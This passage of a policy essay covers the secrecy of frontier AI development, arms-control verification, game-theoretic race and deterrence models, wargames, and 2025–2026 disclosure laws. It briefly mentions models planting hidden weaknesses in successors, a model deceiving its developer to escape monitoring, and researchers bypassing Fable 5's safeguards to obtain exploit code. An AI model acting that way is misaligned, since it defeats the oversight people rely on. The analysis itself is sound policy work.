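Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, objected to secret development in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most human intellectual work. He argued that if a company builds AGI in secret, a few insiders decide whether it is safe, while thousands of experts who might spot a mistake don't know there is anything to check. Those insiders also gain enormous power over everyone else, who had no chance to object.

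Kokotajlo had once expected announcements of progress to make rivals race harder. He came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out about the progress even if the American public did not. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposed giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally.

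A critic replied that this comparison fits American companies poorly, because they probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviets spied on Los Alamos. Publishing internal results and letting employees describe how they use the models would show competitors which research to pursue, help them raise money and let them distil the models. This objection is strongest when the most careful company is ahead, because openness then helps less careful rivals catch up. The critic still thought that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, and put the chance that public pressure would reduce it at 2% to 20%.

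If a company with a comfortable lead would use it for safety work, disclosure that narrows the lead leaves less time for that work, but if the company would only move faster, secrecy mainly keeps the public from reacting. The evidence from GPT-4 is mixed: OpenAI spent months on safety work before the launch but declined the further delay that its forecasters thought would slow the race.

Companies' choices about their internal models also affect people who never use those models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that when a company uses its best systems for AI research, those systems shape its later products and how soon they arrive. Public scrutiny often leads companies to fix problems in released models, but outsiders cannot press for fixes to a model they have never seen.

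Patel wants a rule that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company whose monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon can't trust them to catch a model planting hidden weaknesses in its successor. This is a good argument about monitoring but proves less about misuse, because a company can vet its employees much more easily than millions of strangers. A model could therefore be fit for supervised internal work and still unfit for sale. Patel would let released models refuse to help with frontier AI research, but rivals could still train on their other answers.

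Developers can also release a model to selected outsiders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares public release with giving a defender the newest model while an attacker still has the previous generation. In its calibrated model, the head start lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. This supports delaying public release but not complete secrecy, since a defender can't benefit from a model that stays inside the company.

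METR took a middle position in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and asked companies to publish their policies for handling internal models and to disclose dangerous capabilities without revealing everything about the models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues make a more detailed proposal in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). They want companies to disclose what their internal models can do, which tasks the models perform, how long they run without human steering, and how the companies have tested their safeguards.

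Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosing some of these facts could speed up a race. If a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal use, rivals might feel they had to do the same. They therefore suggest publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the most sensitive figures only to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

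In one such arrangement, METR assessed Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted evidence. But it found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

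## States that cannot see into a rival's programme, 2020–2026

Governments that compete over weapons seldom give each other the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) explain that even a government with nothing to hide may refuse, because inspectors who see enough to prove that it has kept its word may also learn how to attack it.

### Inspections that help an attacker

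An arms control deal therefore has to be transparent enough for the inspecting country to catch cheating, but secure enough that what inspectors learn doesn't make an attack worthwhile.

The two can conflict, as in this invented example, which uses Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal but leaves out discounting. Country B has promised country A not to build a new weapon. Each year, a secret attempt to build it would cost B 1 and have a 10% chance of success, and success would be worth 50 more to B than being caught. B therefore gains 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 from cheating for a year, before counting any lost concessions. In return for B's promise, A makes concessions worth 10, which it withdraws if it detects the attempt or the finished weapon. If A detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ, B's expected loss from cheating is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which exceeds the gain of 4 if τ is above one-third.

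If B could work faster and had a 20% chance of success each year, cheating would be worth 9, and A would have to detect 88% of attempts. Suppose that any inspection able to catch more than 60% would also show A enough about B's bases to make an attack worthwhile. A deal is then possible if B builds slowly, at any detection rate between 33% and 60%, but not if B builds fast, because the inspections A would need would also expose B to attack.

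In Coe and Vaynman's model, the temptation to cheat never rules out a deal by itself, because if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two countries could always make them thorough enough. Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit the building of large warships because spies could count the ships and no country had to admit inspectors.

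Satellites can find a data centre and analysts can estimate how much power it uses, so two countries might agree to limit the number or size of their data centres without sending inspectors. It is much harder to see what the computers inside are doing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. They apply that work to AI in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector can examine a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's army, but one who examines a leading AI model may need to see its algorithms and training data, and the same model may serve banks, drug companies and the air force.

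A model's weights are the most sensitive part of a programme to show an inspector, because an inspector who can copy them has the model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that even full access would leave a rival with doubts. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that passes inspection could be altered soon afterwards. The rival would also have to be sure that no undisclosed model existed, which might mean tracking most of the AI chips in the inspected country.

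Engineers are working on ways to verify one narrow fact about an AI programme without exposing the rest of it. One proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build limits into the chips themselves, so that a rival could check the hardware without inspecting the model. Its designers think it may still need several years of development. Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI in general. The leading states and companies would agree, for example, to run military AI on distinct hardware and isolated networks. Vaynman and Volpe note that long-range missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart until governments put the missiles in underground silos. Their proposal could make AI weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about a laboratory whose most dangerous model is commercial.

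Vaynman and Volpe also expected commercial competition to keep breakthroughs fairly public. That was a reasonable assumption in 2025, but it is much weaker now that companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

### When a country that is behind will gamble

If inspection fails, each government has to guess how a rival will behave when it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that pass by chance through three levels of knowledge about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is safe. As in the 2013 race model, a disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by e, its enmity towards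 its rival.

Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. Let a disaster count as a harm of 1 and losing as a harm of e. At e = 0.5, the expected harm is 0.5 from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45 from deploying, so the laggard deploys. At e = 0.2, the expected harm is 0.2 from waiting and 0.24 from deploying, so it waits. If its technology were so poor that it had only a 2% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, even the more hostile laggard (e = 0.5) would wait, because the expected harm from deploying would be 0.54.

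A lagging competitor is dangerous when it hates to lose and is good enough to have a chance of winning. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can now deploy an equally powerful version with less risk, and in that case a tie is safer than a gap. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has no hope of winning, a gap is safer, because the laggard holds back while it is behind and starts taking risks once it draws level.

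Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if each attempt carries a disaster risk of more than about 20%. If researchers lower that risk to just under 17%, both states use it at every stage of the race, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Further improvements make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore suggests that scientists might sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a larger one. Following this advice is risky because it requires knowing both states' enmity and where the threshold lies. The calculations also assume that the states settle on the safest available equilibrium.

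Both states in the model can see each other's level of knowledge, so the model doesn't directly measure the effect of secrecy. Its results do suggest that a leak may make the race safer if it lifts a hostile and already capable laggard to the leader's level, but can sharply increase the danger if it turns a hopeless laggard into a capable one. A leader that expects its secrets to leak also has a reason to use its advantage quickly.

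Theft of an AI model is probably worse than catching up by gaining knowledge, which in the theoretical model makes a state both more capable and better at managing the risks. A thief who copies the weights gets the capability at once, without the experience of building and testing it. Software is unusually exposed to this because stealing a cyberweapon's code means stealing the weapon, whereas someone who steals a bomb's design still has to build the bomb. Criminals have already stolen cyberweapons from the US government and used them.

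### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which a leader that fears a reckless laggard gives it technology in return for staying out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing permanently.

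In some cases, paying a laggard to stop its research works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal.

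The bargain can depend on the size of the gap. The table gives the result for one set of values, in which the first side to reach transformative AI gains 1 in every later period and the other side loses 4.

| Leader's advantage | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would accept | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers to race | Race |

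If the harm to the loser falls from 4 to 1, the deal becomes impossible at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier.

Stafford and Trager also model cases where one side can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't use the results openly, and an accident would reveal the research. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to hand over one piece of technology at fixed intervals. That arrangement can collapse if the leader makes no new discoveries and runs out of technology to hand over, because the laggard can't tell this from cheating. In both versions, the deal still works for some parameter values. But each version leaves only one side uncertain, while the United States and China would each have doubts about the other.

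Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that could have built a bomb objected, and won a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology in the final text of 1968. Some historians doubt that this was a real bargain, since the United States also helped countries outside the treaty. The effects are disputed too. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

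Another weakness in the comparison follows from Vaynman and Volpe's argument. A country can share reactors and withhold bombs because a reactor is not itself a weapon. But a leader that shares last year's AI model also shares whatever that model can do for an army or for a team building the next model. The leader could keep the weights and offer access over the internet, but the laggard would then rely on a service the leader could switch off, and would lose the ability to resume racing, on which the deal depends.

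### Promising not to abuse an advantage

Some governments may fear that the United States, if it leads in AI, would use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, and they may attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince these governments that it would not use AI this way.

The game has two states, A and B. A is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get what it wants and keep it. A is either restrained, in which case it would gain nothing from dominating B, or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds. A sends a costly signal, and B sees it and decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gets its advantage and decides whether to dominate B.

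Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war, and that if an aggressive A dominated B, A would gain 80 and B would lose 100. These numbers are invented, but the rules are Patell and Guest's. B attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%, because it then expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting.

A cannot reassure B by spending a large sum at once, though countries sometimes show resolve that way. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 100 because it would also get to dominate B later. The aggressive state would therefore pay any sum the restrained one would, so B learns nothing from the payment.

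A signal can work if A bears the cost only when it breaks its word. The table compares four kinds of signal, each costing 90, and shows the result for an aggressive A that has obtained its advantage.

| Signal | When A pays | If A dominates B | If A holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does | −10 | −90 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | −10 | −90 |
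| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it gets the money back if it holds back | −10 | 0 |

With a sunk or installment cost, A loses the 90 whether or not it dominates B, so the cost doesn't deter it. With tied hands or a refundable deposit, even an aggressive A does better by holding back, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces. This works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. If the penalty were 50, an aggressive A would still profit by 30, and B would have good reason to attack.

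B can learn A's type from a signal in one special case, where an aggressive A considers leaving its advantage unused worse than war, perhaps because B might catch up. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 100 or more, such a state would rather fight now than make the promise, so its refusal reveals that it is aggressive.

Governments also change. Patell and Guest calculate that if a restrained A might later turn aggressive, B will refrain from war only if the chance of that is no more than the cost of war divided by B's loss from domination, or 20% here. They say this can undo the tied-hands solution, but that doesn't quite follow from their model, because a penalty of 90 would also stop a state that became aggressive later. The 20% limit matters if B was relying on A's good character, or if a new government would value domination at more than 90.

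In practice, it is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. Broken promises damage a country's reputation, but a country that dominates the world may not care. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a foreign country, where the United States could use them remotely and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But very powerful AI might make the loss of the chips trivial, or help the United States seize them. Milder measures include adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that models are trained to follow, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Some of these measures could alarm a rival rather than reassure it, because a new rule about AI weapons suggests that such weapons are coming.

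Less may be enough if B has other doubts. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible at all, a 60% chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that A would abuse it. The chance of domination is then about 14%, and B doesn't attack even without a signal. The political scientist James Fearon supports the first doubt in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. He thinks even a vastly superior AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the rival can use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect them from networks. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. If an American company tells investors that its technology will change the balance of power, leaders in Beijing will hear that claim too.

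### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, neither makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable, for example by agreeing on which acts would provoke which response and by building data centres away from cities.

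A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI programme must distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial progress early enough to stop the bid. It must also know where the important computers are and, after an attack, find out whether the sabotage worked. The target must work out who attacked it and recognise when an attack is limited.

The main objection is that states can't see well enough to do this. In another invented example, one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and spies report warning signs in 80% of those cases and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would report warning signs for 40 real bids and 95 innocent projects, so about seven in ten reports would be false alarms. States could also overlook a real bid. Investors were slow to react even to DeepSeek's published work, and a state project would not publish anything.

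Defenders of the proposal can answer that deterrence has never required complete knowledge of a rival's programme. A leading AI project needs thousands of people and enormous buildings, and AI companies have been poor at keeping spies out. A government that is unsure can start with a small, covert attack, which does limited harm if the government is wrong. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja also argued later in 2025 that the alternatives are worse, because no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building such trust.

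Mueller points out two problems with relying on small attacks. An attack subtle enough to hide is hard to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish, and a small war can grow into a large one. It is also unclear whether the American industry is vulnerable enough for the threat to work, because it is spread over many companies and sites. Making it more vulnerable would mean persuading private firms to accept worse protection. The proposal also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down American laboratories, because better security would stop China from checking that the United States was not about to dominate it.

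Sarah Kreps sees the long period of uncertainty before AGI as the greatest danger, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps is probably right that ignorance encourages miscalculation, but a faster race also leaves governments less time to interpret what they learn.

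### What players did in 43 games

No government has yet faced these choices with very powerful AI, but people have role-played them. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, each trying to develop an AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three senior facilitators and grouped the recurring patterns they had seen under 12 headings.

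Teams' theft of model weights or algorithms from each other was among the most common events, and cyberespionage was widespread. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so a single winner was less common than the word "race" implies. Company teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Companies tended to side with their own country, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which is the preventive attack that Patell and Guest worry about.

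Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Government teams mostly reacted to the previous generation of AI while companies were building the next.

The facilitators' views also changed. They became more worried about direct military conflict and came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They grew more accepting of a Chinese victory if such an agreement was in place.

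Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what facilitators remembered and thought important, so "common" is based on impressions rather than a count. The designers also built the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players of such a game expect trouble, and stealing a model has no consequences for them outside the game. The games are more useful for showing how one problem can lead to another, such as theft leading to a simultaneous finish and then to war, than for estimating how likely these events are.

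### Is China racing?

The games and many of the models assume a race between the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, suppose that exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. A model that assumes a race can explain how two racing countries behave, but it isn't evidence that China is racing.

American leaders have been open about their own intentions. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 the *New York Times* quoted President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but the American effort to win such a race could provoke China into joining it.

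People who think China is racing can point to its official 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and to heavy state spending on domestic chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is aiming for AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. Patell and Guest also cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's achievement as part of American state power, which suggests that they saw a contest between countries.

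The opposing evidence mainly concerns what the Chinese government wants AI for. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI throughout the economy, including in factories, hospitals and public services, but no date for AGI. China can want to lead in AI, as it said in its 2017 plan, without trying to build superintelligence first. Liang and Wu are businessmen, and their government may not share their ambitions.

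Neither body of evidence settles the matter. Public plans would not mention a secret project, and the lack of a known project offers as little reassurance as it did to General Groves in 1944. American export controls on chips make the evidence even harder to interpret, because China might concentrate on applying existing models whether it had no wish to race or wanted to race but lacked the chips.

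## Rules that require disclosure before harm occurs, 2025–2026

A government can order companies at home, but not foreign rivals, to open their laboratories. It has to decide what to ask them before anyone knows what harm their technology will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

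When companies keep models secret until release, a regulator may not learn of an ability until six months after the company has it. The regulator then has less time to act, because the people who might misuse the ability learn of it at about the same time.

Suppose a model first shows a dangerous ability in January, its developer releases it in July, and criminals start using it for attacks in October. If a regulator learns of the ability in July and needs a year to write a rule, the rule takes effect nine months after the first attacks. If the developer had to report the ability in January, the rule would still be three months late. The rule would be in time only if the regulator had written it beforehand and the report brought it into effect.

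A year is fast for a legislature. California took about that long to pass its law on advanced AI, but the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025. Anticipatory regulation is meant to get this slow work done early, by setting rules before a harm has occurred.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to identify early warning signs, or "canaries", of transformative AI abilities. Experts list the milestones that they think must come before such an ability, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it could bring many other advances closer. Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to the harms of language models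 and to progress towards human-level machine intelligence. They hoped that early warnings would give both the public and officials time to influence the technology.

The method depends on experts correctly predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. It also requires someone outside the company to notice when a model reaches a milestone, which is hard if the model is internal. Even people with access may disagree about whether a model has reached one, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's models of July 2026.

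A warning sign is more useful if a rule takes effect when it appears. Legislators could decide, for instance, that once a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, its developer must meet a certain security standard. Such a rule may be easier to agree on while the danger is hypothetical, since it requires nothing of companies unless the ability appears. But it also gives developers a reason not to test for the ability, or to test in ways unlikely to find it. Someone else therefore has to check the tests, or the developer has to report enough about them for outsiders to judge.

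Compulsory reporting is easier to legislate because legislators don't have to know in advance which abilities will matter. But reporting alone only informs the regulator, who may still have no power to act.

Collingridge had little faith in forecasts and preferred decisions that are easy to reverse. By that standard, how a company releases a model matters a great deal, because it can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

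### California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules require developers of the most advanced models to disclose information before a disaster occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it closer to California's law.

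The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The table covers the code's safety and security chapter and the parts of the Act it is based on.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
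| **What is published** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these help to reduce risk |
| **What goes only to officials** | Incident reports; summaries of the risks from internal use | Incident reports; disclosure statements | Notice that a model will cross the threshold; the full framework; the full model report; incident reports |
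| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Internal models** | The framework must cover them; summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Largely follows California | The code covers risks during development, but the Act mostly leaves out models that a company uses only for itself |
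| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for staff who work on serious risks; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | No protection of its own | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

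SB 53 requires developers to describe their safety work but doesn't set a standard for it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer must then follow the framework it has published. This makes its promises enforceable, but it also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little.

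The incident reports will often come too late to serve as warnings. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in by an unreleased model at another company's computers might therefore not qualify if nobody was hurt. Early warning in California depends more on the frameworks and on the summaries about internal use.

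The European regulator should be the first to hear about a model, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training has finished. A provider that has signed the code must normally also send the Commission its full model report by the time it releases the model. California receives a summary of the risks from internal use, on a reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

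*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published on Public.Law, also lets a California developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A regulator investigating an accident could then find out what the company knew. In the meantime, the redaction would keep the information from rivals and investors, as intended, but also from independent scientists who might have noticed a mistake.

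From January 2027, California will publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports it receives, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The summaries may have to be vague, because so few companies are large enough to be covered that a detailed summary would make them easy to identify.

A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined at most $1 million (0.005% of revenue) for one violation in California, $3 million (0.015%) for a repeated violation in New York, and $600 million (3%) in Europe. New York's legislature had first approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut both by 90%. A company in a close race could easily accept the American fines as an ordinary expense.

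Even larger fines might not be enough in a short race if, as in Han and colleagues' model, exposure matters little unless it takes away a developer's chance to win. Of the three authorities, only the European Commission can take a model off the EU market.

### Will federal law replace the state laws?

Congress could override both American laws, and drafts in each chamber would do so to some extent. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws but also to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

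Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November elections, though she thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

The Trump administration has also challenged state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That law regulates how companies use AI to make decisions about people, so the case may be of little use in predicting whether laws that only require disclosure will survive.

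The Senate's draft would give up state disclosure rules in exchange for a federal power that no state has. That might be a good trade if the federal government could also see what it was blocking. If a law suspended the state rules without replacing them, the federal government would have to rely on what companies chose to share.

### Models that fall below the line

Computing power is a convenient basis for a law because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can test the model yet. It is also a crude measure of danger, and it is becoming less accurate. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their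 computing power had usually been too high, so an outsider relying on those estimates could have wrongly thought that the American laws covered some of these models.

SB 53 applies to Anthropic as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the law's threshold. It must then publish a framework if its revenue is high enough. But it must publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, though for most of its 2026 models, SB 53 would not have required a less willing company in the same position to do so.

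The next table applies the two thresholds to one real model and three invented ones. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (California, New York)? |
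|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the basis of R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| A: 7 × 10²⁵ at first, then 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, because later training counts |
| B: 5 × 10²⁴, using text that a larger model spent 2 × 10²⁵ writing | 5 × 10²⁴, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ with the writing | Yes, because producing training data counts | No |
| C: 6 × 10²⁵, then run as 10,000 copies working together | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

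A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses models trained by unusually efficient methods, small models that learned from a larger one, and models that get much of their ability from computing power used after training. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with one-thirtieth as many operations as the threshold.

As methods improve, more models will fall below the computing-power threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would take 10²⁶ a year later and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after that. The threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models with that ability.

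The EU can change which models its rules cover more easily than California can. The Commission can change its threshold without a new Act, and it can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as those above it. In California, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change the definitions.

Lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ would include more of the leading models, though still not V3, along with models that are behind the frontier and probably harmless. It would be more sensible to use computing power to decide which developers have to test their models, and to base any further requirements on the results. Another option is to cover the whole company once it spends enough on research, so that its efficient models are covered too. New York's original bill had a version of this, since it also considered whether training had cost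 more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But that was the cost of the model's computing power, which also falls as models become more efficient.

### Two federal interventions in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and use it to decide which are "covered frontier models". According to Breaking Defense (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the definition after consulting other agencies. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The House Republican Policy Committee stresses in its one-page summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the order creates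 no compulsory licence or clearance.

The benchmark would catch an efficient model that the state laws miss if the model were good at hacking. It might miss a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology or its ability to build its own successor. A review before release also doesn't cover a model that its developer never intends to release.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration imposed compulsory export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected security specialists, had fewer. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models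 offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

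The cause turned out to be a report from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

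If that is right, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people over an ability they could get elsewhere. But the account comes from the company that lost the most, and the government has published no technical case, so outsiders can't tell whether the government misread the report or knew something else. The government also had more reason to be cautious than the Amazon report alone suggests, because Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and a small gap in the safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones.

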